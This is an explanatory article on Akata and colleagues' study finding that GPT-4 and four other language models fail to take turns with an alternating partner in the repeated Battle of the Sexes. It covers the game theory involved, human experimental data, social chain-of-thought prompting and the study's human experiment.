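# Elif Akata's finding that GPT-4 fails to take turns in the repeated Battle of the Sexes

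## The Battle of the Sexes and the convention of taking turns

The Battle of the Sexes is a two-player game in which both players gain only by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly with the same partner often take turns, both choosing one player's preferred option in one round and the other's in the next. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 failed to take turns with a simple program that switched options every round, and kept choosing its own preferred option over ten rounds.

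Elif Akata, the first author, ran the experiments. *AI Meets Game Theory*, a news item on the study from the German research centre Helmholtz Munich, lists Akata as a doctoral candidate at the centre's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The five co-authors work there, at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics and at the University of Tübingen. The team posted a preprint in May 2023, and *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the paper in March 2025 and published it that May. The published article covers more models than the preprint, adds an experiment with 195 people, and differs from the preprint in some of its numbers.

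### The game and its equilibria

The traditional story is about a couple who want to spend an evening together. One would rather watch football and the other would rather see a ballet, but neither enjoys going alone. Akata and colleagues gave the outcomes these values in points, with player 1's points first:

| | Player 2: Football | Player 2: Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
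| **Player 1: Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Player 1 prefers Football and player 2 prefers Ballet. When both choose the same option, the player who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, meaning that each earns its player the most possible given the other player's strategy. Two are easy to find in the table. If player 2 chooses Football, player 1 gets 10 points by choosing it too and nothing otherwise. If player 1 chooses Football, player 2 gets 7 points by choosing it too and nothing otherwise. Neither player gains by changing alone, so both choosing Football is an equilibrium. Both choosing Ballet is an equilibrium for the same reason.

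There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random. Suppose player 2 chooses Ballet with probability *q*. Player 1 then expects 10(1 − *q*) points from Football and 7*q* from Ballet, and is willing to randomise only if the two are equal. Solving 10(1 − *q*) = 7*q* gives *q* = 10/17, or about 59%. The game is symmetric, so player 1 chooses Football with the same probability. They both choose Football with probability 10/17 × 7/17 and both choose Ballet with probability 7/17 × 10/17, so they match in 140/289, or about 48%, of rounds. Each earns an average of 70/17, or about 4.1, points a round, well below the 7 points that even the less favoured player gets when both always choose the same option.

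The mixed equilibrium is a poor outcome, but it is the usual prediction for a single round between strangers who cannot talk. The two pure equilibria need one player to insist and the other to give way, and the players have no basis in the game for deciding who should do which. People do about as badly as the theory suggests. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, cite earlier one-shot experiments in which as many as 60% of attempts ended in a mismatch.

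### Taking turns as an equilibrium

Over ten rounds with the same partner, players can take turns getting their preferred option. If they do this perfectly, each gets 10 points in five rounds and 7 in the other five, for a total of 85. If they always choose football, player 1 gets 100 points and player 2 gets 70. The joint total is 170 either way, because every match produces 17 points, but turn-taking splits it equally. Each player's 85 points is also more than double the 41 they could expect from randomising in every round.

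Taking turns is an equilibrium of the ten-round game that Akata and colleagues used, so their description of it as "not a straightforward equilibrium" is misleading for that game. Suppose two players plan to meet at the football in odd rounds and at the ballet in even rounds, whatever happens along the way. If player 1 chose Football in round 2, player 2 would still be at the ballet, and player 1 would get nothing instead of 7. Player 1 would not gain in later rounds either, because player 2's plan does not depend on what player 1 does. The same reasoning applies to both players in every round. *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games* (Sibly, Tisdell and Evans, 2015) states the general rule that any sequence of one-round equilibria is an equilibrium of the finitely repeated game.

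Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes needs no threat of punishment, because in every round, including the last, a player who deviates alone earns less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player earns more by betraying the other whatever the other does, and a known last round undermines cooperation in all the earlier ones.

A more charitable reading of the remark is that turn-taking is one equilibrium among many. Each of the ten rounds has two pure equilibria, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, fixed sequences in which the players always match. Every one of these sequences is an equilibrium, and the players have to agree on one without talking.

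In *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) explain why taking turns is hard even for perfectly rational players. Two players in identical positions, with the same information, have no basis for one to start by insisting and the other by yielding, so at first they can only randomise. After their first match, both know who got the better outcome and who got the worse one, and they can use that difference to coordinate in later rounds.

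Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, turned this idea into a full strategy. Their paper is theoretical, and is a draft of the 2008 article that Akata and colleagues cite. In the strategy, both players randomise until they first match, then alternate. If either player breaks the pattern, both return to the mixed equilibrium permanently. Lau and Mui proved that this is an equilibrium of a game with no final round, however much or little the players care about the future. They also found that switching every round gives higher payoffs than slower rotations, in which each player gets their preferred outcome for two or more rounds in a row.

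The same approach works for ten rounds. Working backwards from the last round with payoffs of 10 and 7 shows that each player can expect about 76 points from randomising until the first match and alternating afterwards. In round 1 each player should toss a fair coin, because a match there gives both of them 85 points, whoever gets their preferred option first. About half of such tosses produce a match, so a pair loses roughly one round on average before it starts alternating. Players can therefore coordinate without communicating and lose few points, provided that both expect to alternate once they have matched. If they expected instead to repeat the first match for the rest of the game, getting their preferred option in that match would matter far more, and both would insist on it more often and for longer.

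Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that players choose alternation, out of 1,024 possible patterns, because it is simple. When players value early points slightly more than late ones, strict alternation slightly favours whoever goes first. A fairer sequence always gives the next good turn to the player who is behind, but it is complicated to follow, and each player would have to trust the other to think of it. Alternation is almost as fair and much easier to think of. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook on game theory, which Lau and Mui quote, also expected players to settle into alternation after some "preliminary jockeying".

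### How often people take turns

Akata and colleagues cite four works for the claim that people often converge on turn-taking. Lau and Mui's work has no human data, and the other three have very different amounts.

The earliest is a 2001 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, which Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues (2002) describe in detail in *Learning Strategies*. Twenty-four pairs played 50 rounds. A match gave one player 18 points and the other 6, and a mismatch gave each player 3. Both players saw all the payoffs and learned the other's choice after every round. Most pairs averaged close to 12 points per player, the average that alternation produces. This evidence is indirect, since a pair that spent 25 rounds at one option and 25 at the other would have the same average, but regular turn-taking is a much more likely explanation.

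*Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes* (Andalman and Kemp, 2004) is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course project, mostly about a computer model of learning. Andalman and Kemp also had eight pairs of people play 30 rounds for sweets. They plotted the pairs' average payoffs instead of counting how many pairs alternated, so the project adds little evidence about how often people take turns. More usefully, they observed that people rarely let a partner keep the better outcome for long.

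The experiment in *Learning to Alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2018) is the most informative of the three. Twenty pairs played 40 rounds, with payoffs of 15 and 9 for a match and nothing for a mismatch. The researchers had tried to recruit people with little experience of games in which turn-taking matters. They classified each pair by its last four rounds. Forty per cent of the pairs were alternating, and had started in round 8 on average. Another 30% had settled on a single option, typically by round 5 or 6, and the remaining 30% did neither. This method somewhat undercounts turn-taking, because a pair that swaps every five rounds can be classified as having settled on one option.

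The share that alternated fell to 29% when Arifovic and Ledyard hid each player's payoffs from the other, and to 5% when they also made the payoffs unequal. GPT-4 had both players' full payoffs, which were symmetric, so 40% is the relevant figure for comparison.

Other experiments found higher rates. Sibly and colleagues had 16 pairs play 30 rounds, in which a match gave one player 20 points and the other 10. They counted a pair as taking turns if it switched four times in a row. Ten pairs did so without communicating, and 15 of 16 did when the players could exchange messages. Kuzmics and colleagues report that their pairs overwhelmingly took turns. Sibly and colleagues, citing the 2014 version of that work, put the share at 93%, while Romero and Zhang put it at more than 80%.

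People often take turns, but the rate ranges from 40% to above 90%, and a sizeable minority never do. Stubbornness is common among them. Across the three games that Sibly and colleagues tested without communication, every pair that failed to take turns included at least one player who chose the more aggressive option in at least three-quarters of rounds. Two of those games rewarded such play more than the Battle of the Sexes does. Even so, a player who sticks to a preferred option is behaving as some people do.

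The convention also depends on both players seeing the same arrangement as fair. Romero and Zhang tested this by raising one player's reward for the better outcome to as much as five times the other's. Equal turns then no longer gave equal rewards, and some players tried for equal turns while others tried for equal rewards. Pairs coordinated in fewer than half of these games. In Akata and colleagues' game, equal turns do give equal rewards, and the conflict is mild. The better outcome is worth 1.4 times as much as the worse one, compared with about 1.7 times in Arifovic and Ledyard's symmetric game and twice in Sibly and colleagues'. According to Lau and Mui's analysis, a smaller gap makes players less aggressive and turn-taking easier to reach.

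How quickly people start alternating is a weaker point of comparison with GPT-4, because human pairs had to find the pattern together, whereas GPT-4's opponent followed it from the start. Pairs that took until round 8 to start alternating would have had almost no time to benefit from it in a ten-round game. Akata and colleagues' alternating player switches every round whatever its partner does, starting with the partner's preferred option. The best response is to match it in every round, which earns 85 points and requires no negotiation.

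People in experiments sometimes have partners a little like this. In the pairs that Arifovic and Ledyard regard as typical of quick alternation, one player alternates from the first round, evidently with the idea already in mind, and the other soon notices and joins in. In their computer simulations, 5% of pairs ended up alternating when neither simulated player began with the idea, compared with 91% when exactly one did. However, none of these experiments paired people with a fixed alternating program for ten rounds, which would be the closest human counterpart to GPT-4's task.

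The standard mathematical models of learning do not reproduce the turn-taking seen in people. In the best known, fictitious play, a player tracks how often the other has chosen each option and responds to that average. Hanaki and colleagues note that two such players end up repeating one of the pure equilibria. Fictitious play does worse against the alternating player. At least half of the opponent's past choices are always Football, and at an even split Football is worth an average of 5 points to player 1 and Ballet only 3.5. A player who responds to the average therefore chooses Football every time, matches in half the rounds and collects 50 points, the same as a player who chose Football every time without looking at the opponent's moves. To do better, a player has to pay attention to the order of those moves. Hanaki and colleagues got their simulated players to alternate by letting them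 learn whole strategies with a short memory, and Andalman and Kemp did it by giving theirs a model of an opponent that moves between two internal states.

Akata and colleagues were interested in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. When they began their work, researchers were already disputing whether language models had it. Some had reported that GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, did well on standard tests of it, and others had replied that the scores depended on how the questions were worded. GPT-4 then passed versions of the tests that GPT-3.5 had failed, which is why Akata and colleagues paid it particular attention. Unlike a written test, their game required GPT-4 to act on its predictions, since a player who correctly expects the other to choose Ballet still earns nothing by choosing Football.

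## GPT-4 and four other models in the repeated game

Akata and colleagues ran the game entirely in text. They rewrote the payoff table as four sentences, one for each combination of choices. One sentence told player 1, for example, that if both players chose Option J, it would win 10 points and the other player 7. The letters J and F replaced the names Football and Ballet, so that a model could not lean on what it had absorbed about the traditional story. In the example that they print, J stands for Football and F for Ballet. Each round then had three steps:

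1. Each player received a prompt with the rules, the fact that it would play ten rounds with the same partner, a record of the rounds so far, and a question asking which option it chose.
2. Each player answered with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at one time. Neither saw the other's answer first.
3. The researchers added a line to each player's record with both choices and both scores, and started the next round.

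The record was the model's only memory of the game. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0 so that it would always give its most probable answer. It could output only one token, so it could not reason in writing before choosing. The basic prompt did not give the model a goal, such as earning as many points as possible.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its older text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They played each other, copies of themselves and three simple programs. One program always chose Football, one always chose Ballet, and the third was the alternating player.

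### Fifty points instead of 85

As player 1, GPT-4 chose Football in all ten rounds against the alternating player. Its partner chose Football only in the odd rounds, so the two matched in five rounds, a coordination rate of 50%. GPT-4 earned 5 × 10 = 50 points and its partner earned 5 × 7 = 35.

If GPT-4 had followed the pattern, each player would have earned 85. That standard is slightly harsh, because GPT-4 could not have known in round 2 that its partner would alternate. But a more cautious player that chose Football for four rounds, saw its partner go back and forth twice, and followed the pattern from round 5 would still have earned 71.

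| Player 1's choices | Rounds matched | Player 1's points | Alternating player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football every round (GPT-4) | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Football until round 4, then follows the pattern | 8 | 71 | 65 |
| Follows the pattern from the start | 10 | 85 | 85 |

GPT-4's failure to take turns hurt its partner more than itself, but both lost, so selfishness alone does not explain it. A purely selfish player who recognised the alternating pattern would have followed it.

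### When insisting pays

Over ten rounds, choosing Football every time earns more than taking turns only if the partner chooses Ballet at most once. Taking turns earns 85 points. Always choosing Football earns 100 if the partner always gives way, 90 if the partner chooses Ballet once, in round 2, and then gives way, and 80 if the partner tries Ballet a second time before giving way.

Player 1 also has less reason to insist on Football as the game goes on. If it chooses Football in a round when its partner chooses Ballet, it gives up 7 points. In return, it can gain at most 3 extra points in each later round that would otherwise have been the partner's turn. In round 6, only two such rounds remain, 8 and 10, so it can gain at most 6 points. From round 6 onwards, therefore, player 1 could not gain by insisting, even if its partner gave in immediately afterwards.

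GPT-4's later choices would make sense only if it thought its partner was likely enough to choose Football in the same round. If *p* is the probability of that, Football gives GPT-4 10*p* expected points and Ballet gives it 7(1 − *p*), so Football is the better choice only if *p* is above 7/17, or about 41%. After five rounds of strict alternation, such a belief would be hard to defend, and GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves when the researchers asked it to. Insisting on Football could not have changed those moves, because they were fixed in advance.

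People sometimes insist on their preferred outcome too. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) gave players information about each other's intelligence. This disrupted coordination in a Battle of the Sexes with a small gap between the two payoffs, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, although their partners were able to give way.

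### Partners that never change

GPT-4 gave way more often to some partners than to others. As player 1 against the program that always chose Ballet, it gave way in six of the ten rounds and earned 42 of a possible 70 points. As player 2, it preferred Ballet and played against the program that always chose Football. It never gave way and earned nothing, when choosing Football every round would have earned it 70 points. This loss is twice the 35 points it gave up against the alternating player.

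Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 plays well against partners who stick to one option, such as the program that always chooses Football. For that program, the claim holds only when GPT-4 is player 1, because it then gets 100 points by choosing the option it already prefers.

As player 1, GPT-4 behaved a little like someone using fictitious play, which means responding to a partner's average behaviour. Such a player sticks with Football against the alternating player but switches to Ballet against a partner who always chooses it, though usually sooner than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's play as player 2 does not fit this account. The game is symmetric, so a rational player would treat the two roles alike, and only the text of the prompt differs between them. In the printed example, player 1's preferred option is called J and comes first in the rules, while player 2's is called F and comes last. These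 differences may have affected how readily GPT-4 gave way, but the researchers did not test that against these two programs.

When GPT-4 played a copy of itself, the two matched in 60% of rounds, and player 1 chose Football in only 40%. The figures were the same when GPT-4 played the program that always chose Ballet. Most likely, player 2 chose Ballet in every round and player 1 gradually switched to it, which would have earned them 60 and 42 points respectively.

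The alternating player also failed to coordinate with a copy of itself. Each copy opens with the option the other prefers, so player 1 chooses Ballet and player 2 chooses Football. Both then switch every round, so they never match. Two people could recover from this start if one of them broke the pattern for a round, but the program can't, so it can take turns only with a partner who adapts to it.

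### The other four models

Here are the coordination rates of the five models with the three programs, leaving out the easy case of player 1 with a partner that always chose Football:

| Model | As player 1, with alternating player | As player 1, with always Ballet | As player 2, with alternating player | As player 2, with always Football | As player 2, with always Ballet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
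| GPT-4 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 60% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

All five models failed to take turns with the alternating player. As player 1, GPT-4, both text-davinci models and Llama 2 chose Football in every round. Claude 2 chose Ballet once, in a round when its partner did too, and so earned 57 points to GPT-4's 50. As player 2, Claude 2 did worse than the other four models.

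Very different behaviour can produce the same 50%, however. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 chose Football in every round, with every partner, in both roles, so they matched each other in 100% of rounds, the best possible result. A bias towards one answer, either because of its letter or because it came first in the prompt, is a simpler explanation than generosity for why they chose Football even as player 2, when matching on it earned them fewer points. Both models also cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever their partner did, and cooperation is the first option in that game's payoff table.

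Akata and colleagues left six other models from the MPT, Falcon and Llama 2 families out of the main experiments because of this kind of bias. Those models chose the first option presented more than 95% of the time, whichever option it was. In this game, Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-002 are hard to tell apart from the excluded models.

As player 2, text-davinci-003 preferred Ballet, but with a partner that always chose Ballet it chose Football every time and earned nothing. With a partner that always chose Football, it chose Ballet in nine rounds out of ten. Stubbornness does not explain this, since the model could have had its preferred option in every round with the first partner. Claude 2 had a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4 was the only model that, as player 2, chose its preferred option every time its partner chose it.

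GPT-4 scored better than the other players on average, by a small margin of 0.28 standard deviations. As player 1, it benefited from partners that always chose Football, earning 100 points against each of the Football program, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002. As player 2, it earned 0, 0 and 7 points against them, respectively.

### Scores across six families of games

The researchers chose the Battle of the Sexes after a much wider survey of games with two players and two options each. They sorted these games into six families: win-win, biased, Prisoner's Dilemma, unfair, cyclic and second-best. In win-win games, both players can get their best outcome at the same time. The Battle of the Sexes is a biased game.

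Akata and colleagues report a total of 1,224 ten-round games, including 396 biased games and 63 from the Prisoner's Dilemma family. This total seems to be left over from their 2023 preprint, which covered three models. Three models make nine pairings when each can be player 1 or player 2, so 1,224 games would be 136 per pairing. At that rate, the 25 pairings of five models would give 3,400 games.

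The researchers scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had done whatever was best for it in every round. GPT-4 had the highest score in all six families of games, with 0.992 in win-win games, 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.798 in biased games. Claude 2 was close behind in biased games at 0.794, followed by text-davinci-003 at 0.761, Llama 2 at 0.632 and text-davinci-002 at 0.629.

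This measure is a poor guide to how well a model coordinates. In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, a player scores 1 (100 points) only if its partner gives way every time, while perfect turn-taking scores 0.85. GPT-4's game against the alternating player would score 0.50. Both players can score 1 in a win-win game but not in the Battle of the Sexes, so some of the drop from 0.992 to 0.798 is due to the games themselves.

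The 0.798 also can't be compared directly with the 0.85, because the sample payoff tables for the six families use values from 1 to 4, so a player who got the worst outcome in every round would still score 0.25. All five models scored lowest in second-best games rather than biased games. In second-best games, both players do better by jointly settling for their second-best outcome. The researchers picked the Battle of the Sexes for closer study because people often solve games of this kind by forming a convention.

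In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after the other player defected once, even when that player was a program that defected only in round 1. Against that program, GPT-4 scored 90 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned it 72.

### Would a different prompt have changed the result?

A model's answers can depend heavily on wording, so Akata and colleagues repeated the game against the alternating player with several changes. They replaced J and F with other pairs of letters, X and Q or R and H, and replaced points with dollars or coins. In every combination, GPT-4 chose its preferred option each time and matched the other player in half the rounds. Changing the order of the options did not help. Neither did cover stories about a cooking competition and a collaborative project, although the second might seem more likely to encourage cooperation.

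In the most useful check, the researchers shifted the payoffs in small steps, from a game in which GPT-4 preferred one option to a game in which it preferred the other. GPT-4 did not adapt to its partner or alternate in any of these games, but its constant choice changed to whichever option it now preferred. This rules out a fixed bias toward one letter or position as the explanation for GPT-4's behavior, though that explanation fits Llama 2 and text-davinci-002.

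These variations matter more because the main comparison rests on few games. Every coordination rate in it is a multiple of 10%, as a single ten-round game per pairing would produce. Repeating a game would add nothing if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but GPT-4 apparently did not. As player 2, it faced four partners that chose Football in every round: the Football program, Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Its prompts in these games would have been identical until its own answers diverged, yet it matched its partners' choice in 0%, 0%, 10% and 60% of rounds, respectively. Either its answers varied at temperature 0 or something else changed between runs, such as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was serving.

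A difference as large as 0% versus 60% makes any single cell in the comparison uncertain. The result against the alternating player is much more reliable because it was the same in every variation. The finding that GPT-4 gives way as player 1 but not as player 2 lacks that support.

In all of these checks, GPT-4's partner kept alternating whatever GPT-4 did. A person who chose Ballet in round 2 and failed to get a match might insist on Ballet again in round 3, or give up and settle for Football. Insisting would lower GPT-4's score and settling would raise it, so its score with people could be lower or higher than 50. The checks also don't show whether GPT-4 kept choosing Football because it missed the pattern in its partner's moves or because it recognised the pattern and failed to use it.

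## Prediction, prompting and the test with human players

To find out whether GPT-4 could see the pattern in its partner's moves, Akata and colleagues asked it to predict them.

### Predicting the partner's moves

The researchers ran this test in two versions. In one, GPT-4 played the game, and they also asked it which option the other player would choose next. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. In the other, GPT-4 was an observer. The researchers showed it a history from its own game against the alternating player, described as a game between two other players, and asked what player 2 would do next. GPT-4 predicted correctly from round 3 onwards.

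GPT-4 could hardly have predicted better as an observer, because the alternating player has made only two moves before round 3, the fewest that could suggest a pattern. Even the slower result is unlikely to be luck, since random guessing would get rounds 5 to 10 all correct about once in 64 tries.

GPT-4's predictions as a player and as an observer differed in only one or two rounds, however. It must have got round 4 wrong as a player and right as an observer. Its predictions for round 3 may also have differed, but those after round 4 were the same. The article shows predictions from only one game for each version.

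### The researchers' explanation

Akata and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could predict the alternating pattern but did not act on it, and that it strongly tended to stick with its preferred option. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict correctly what another agent will do "literal theory of mind", and the ability to adapt one's own choices well to it "functional theory of mind".

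The prediction tests show that the pattern wasn't too hard for GPT-4. They don't show that base GPT-4, which is GPT-4 asked only for its choice, was making any prediction. Someone who knows that a shop closes on Mondays can still walk there on a Monday because they didn't think about what day it was. GPT-4 made its correct predictions in answer to a direct question, which the researchers never asked base GPT-4.

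Telling GPT-4 in the prompt that its partner alternates would help to settle this. If it still chose its preferred option every time, it would not be using that information. The article does not report this test for the Battle of the Sexes, only a similar one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns 95 points, the maximum. However, defecting earns more points in each round of that game whatever the other player does, so GPT-4 did not need to predict the other player's moves to choose best.

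Akata and colleagues also compare GPT-4 to autistic children, in whom they say researchers have seen similar differences between social and non-social versions of the same situation. They cite a 1996 article by J. Swettenham about teaching such children to think of the mind as a camera. The comparison is loose because the observer version of the prediction test took GPT-4 out of the game but was still about what another player would choose, so it was not really non-social. Even a close resemblance in behaviour would not show that the cause was the same.

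More speculatively, the researchers suggest that GPT-4 is weak at planning ahead because its training consisted of predicting the next token. They base this on other tests, in which GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round of a game or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. People often cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

Poor planning would not explain the failure to take turns, whatever those tests show about planning. Matching the alternating player is the better choice in each round taken alone, so it requires no planning.

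### Social chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Akata and colleagues use a version they call social chain-of-thought (SCoT), in which the model predicts the other player's move before choosing its own. They also describe SCoT as asking the model to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes, and relate it to computer exercises that ask autistic children to do the same.

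With this prompt, GPT-4 as player 1 chose Football in the first four rounds, then began alternating and matched its alternating partner in all six remaining rounds. Their coordination rate rose from 50% to 80%. GPT-4 scored 71 points and its partner 65, compared with 50 and 35 without the prompt.

The timing fits the researchers' explanation well. GPT-4 started to alternate in the same round in which it had started to predict correctly as a player. SCoT made its choices follow its predictions, but it still scored 14 points less than it would have with perfect turn-taking, because it took four rounds to recognise the pattern.

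But the improvement did not carry over to the other role. The article's text mentions only the game in which GPT-4 was player 1, while its chart of results also covers games as player 2:

| Partner | Base GPT-4 as player 1 | SCoT as player 1 | Base GPT-4 as player 2 | SCoT as player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating player | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Always Football | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
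| Always Ballet | 60% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| text-davinci-003 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| text-davinci-002 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Claude 2 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Base GPT-4 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 100% |

As player 2, GPT-4 with SCoT matched the alternating player in 30% of rounds, fewer than if it had chosen the same option every round. It earned 30 points at most, compared with 50 for base GPT-4. Averaged over the two roles, SCoT raised coordination with the alternating player from 50% to only 55%.

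The article gives only the overall rate for this game, so the reason is hard to establish. One possible cause is a habit of expecting the partner to repeat its last move, which is always wrong for a partner who switches every round, though always right for one who never switches. Chance may also have affected both this rate and the 80%, since each figure appears to come from a single game of ten rounds. Base GPT-4 still failed when the researchers changed the wording, labels and payoffs, but the article reports no such checks for its success with SCoT.

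SCoT greatly improved GPT-4's score with most other partners. As player 2 with the program that always chose Football, base GPT-4 had earned nothing, but with SCoT it chose Football from the first round and earned 70 points. As player 1 with the program that always chose Ballet, GPT-4 with SCoT switched to Ballet after one round and earned 63 points instead of 42.

Much of this improvement came from giving way rather than taking turns. When base GPT-4 was player 1 and GPT-4 with SCoT was player 2, both chose Football in every round, so the base version got 100 points and the SCoT version got 70. With the roles reversed, the SCoT version gave up its preferred option in nine rounds out of ten. SCoT still helped the player that used it, because a 7-point match is better than no match, but the partner that did not give way gained more.

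Two copies of GPT-4 with SCoT did not take turns either. They coordinated in every round by always choosing Football, which gave 100 points to player 1 and only 70 to player 2. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 got the same result by choosing Football whatever their partner did.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason not to expect more from SCoT. Kang treats SCoT as one-step reasoning, in which an agent predicts the other's next move and responds only to that prediction. Under certain assumptions about how agents learn, Kang proved that such agents eventually settle close to an equilibrium of the single round. The proof does not establish which equilibrium, and in the Battle of the Sexes, choosing Football together every time qualifies, as does taking turns. An agent that responds only to the predicted next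 move has no reason to try to move its partner from an unequal arrangement to a fairer one.

### The experiment with people

Akata and colleagues then tested GPT-4 with 195 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in random order, and received a small bonus for every point. The researchers told participants that they might be playing with a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played with GPT-4. One group played with the base version in both games, and the other played with the SCoT version. After each game, participants guessed whether their partner had been human.

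In the Battle of the Sexes, participants scored more with the SCoT version (β = 0.74). The data were about 81 times as likely if the prompt made a difference as if it made none. The unit of the estimate is unclear. The article plots scores in points per round, and if the estimate is in the same unit, participants scored about 7 points more over ten rounds with SCoT. Elsewhere the article describes its regression estimates as standardised, which would make the unit a standard deviation.

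Participants also coordinated more often with the SCoT version (β = 0.33). If this estimate comes from a logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, an effect of this size would raise a coordination rate of 50% to about 58%. That improvement is much smaller than the jump from 50% to 80% with the alternating player.

Neither measure shows whether people and GPT-4 took turns. A participant who insisted on one option would also coordinate and score more with a partner that gave way, as GPT-4 with SCoT often did with other models. GPT-4's role might matter too, because it performed differently as player 1 and player 2, but the article's account of the experiment does not include its role.

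In the Prisoner's Dilemma, SCoT made no clear difference to participants' scores (β = 0.10), though the two players cooperated somewhat more often (β = 0.24).

Participants were more likely to think that the SCoT version was human (β = 0.54). The confidence interval printed with that estimate is probably a copying error, because it does not contain the estimate and is identical to the interval for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

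In Helmholtz Munich's news item, Akata said that GPT-4's behaviour with the social prompt "felt much more human" and that "human participants often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". The experiment supports the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 with SCoT could pass for a person, because no participant played with a human. People might have doubted a human partner just as often, particularly when they could see only a series of choices between two options.

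Akata expects this kind of research to lead to uses in health care, such as an AI that can "encourage a patient to stay on their medication", support someone with anxiety or guide a conversation about difficult choices. The experiment did not test these uses, since its participants were not patients and had no conversation with GPT-4.

### What the prompt added

Akata and colleagues describe SCoT as a more explicit way to make a model use theory of mind. But the prompt also split the task into steps. Base GPT-4 had to answer in one token, so it had to find the pattern, predict the other player's next move and work out its best response before producing any text. With SCoT, GPT-4 had already written down its prediction when it made its choice, so it only had to work out the best response.

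GPT-4 could evidently do each of these steps separately. It predicted the alternation when asked, and as player 1 it matched its partner once it had a correct prediction in its context. It may have had trouble doing both at once without writing anything down. If so, it would have the same trouble with problems that involve no other player, and calling it a failure of theory of mind would be misleading.

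SCoT may also have given GPT-4 a clearer goal. In the basic prompt, GPT-4 is asked which option it chooses but isn't told to earn points. Riemer and colleagues print a later version of the social prompt, in which the final question is which option is "best to choose for you", given the prediction. If Akata and colleagues used similar wording, some of the improvement could have come from asking for the best choice.

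The article does not report a non-social control, which would help to separate these possibilities. The researchers could have let GPT-4 reason in writing without mentioning the other player's next move. They could also have replaced the other player with a machine that alternates between J and F, and given GPT-4 10 points for matching one letter and 7 for matching the other. If base GPT-4 had kept choosing the 10-point letter, and asking it to predict the machine's next letter had fixed the problem, the social part of SCoT would have been unnecessary. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that SCoT overlaps a good deal with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning.

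Later work gives another reason to doubt that SCoT helps only by improving predictions. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used the prompt in a game between an employee, who can work or shirk, and an employer, who can inspect or not. The prompt raised the scores of all three models they tried it on, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse. Groups that switched options more often also tended to score higher, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

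## Later experiments on theory of mind and on newer models

Akata and colleagues present GPT-4's failure to take turns as a potential failure mode and do not claim that GPT-4 lacks theory of mind. Their results are consistent with a model that can predict what another player will do but does not act on the prediction. Whether such a model has theory of mind depends on how one defines the term.

In *Position*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. Psychologists mostly test people's theory of mind by asking for predictions. In one well-known test, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the test-taker has to say where the owner will look for it. Psychologists rarely check whether people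 also use such predictions in their own decisions, because people generally do. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume the same of language models, so a test that asks only for predictions leaves out functional theory of mind.

### Measuring predictions and choices separately

The definition of literal theory of mind can include predictions about beliefs, intentions or emotions, but in their experiments Riemer and colleagues measure only the percentage of the partner's moves that a model predicts correctly.

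The researchers measure functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points that a player loses by not playing the best response to its partner. Over *T* rounds, regret per round is

(1/*T*) × Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

where *b*ₜ is what the best response would earn in round *t* and *r*ₜ is what the model earned. Against the alternating player, for example, GPT-4 earned 50 points when it could have earned 85, so it lost 3.5 points a round. With SCoT it earned 71 and lost 1.4 a round.

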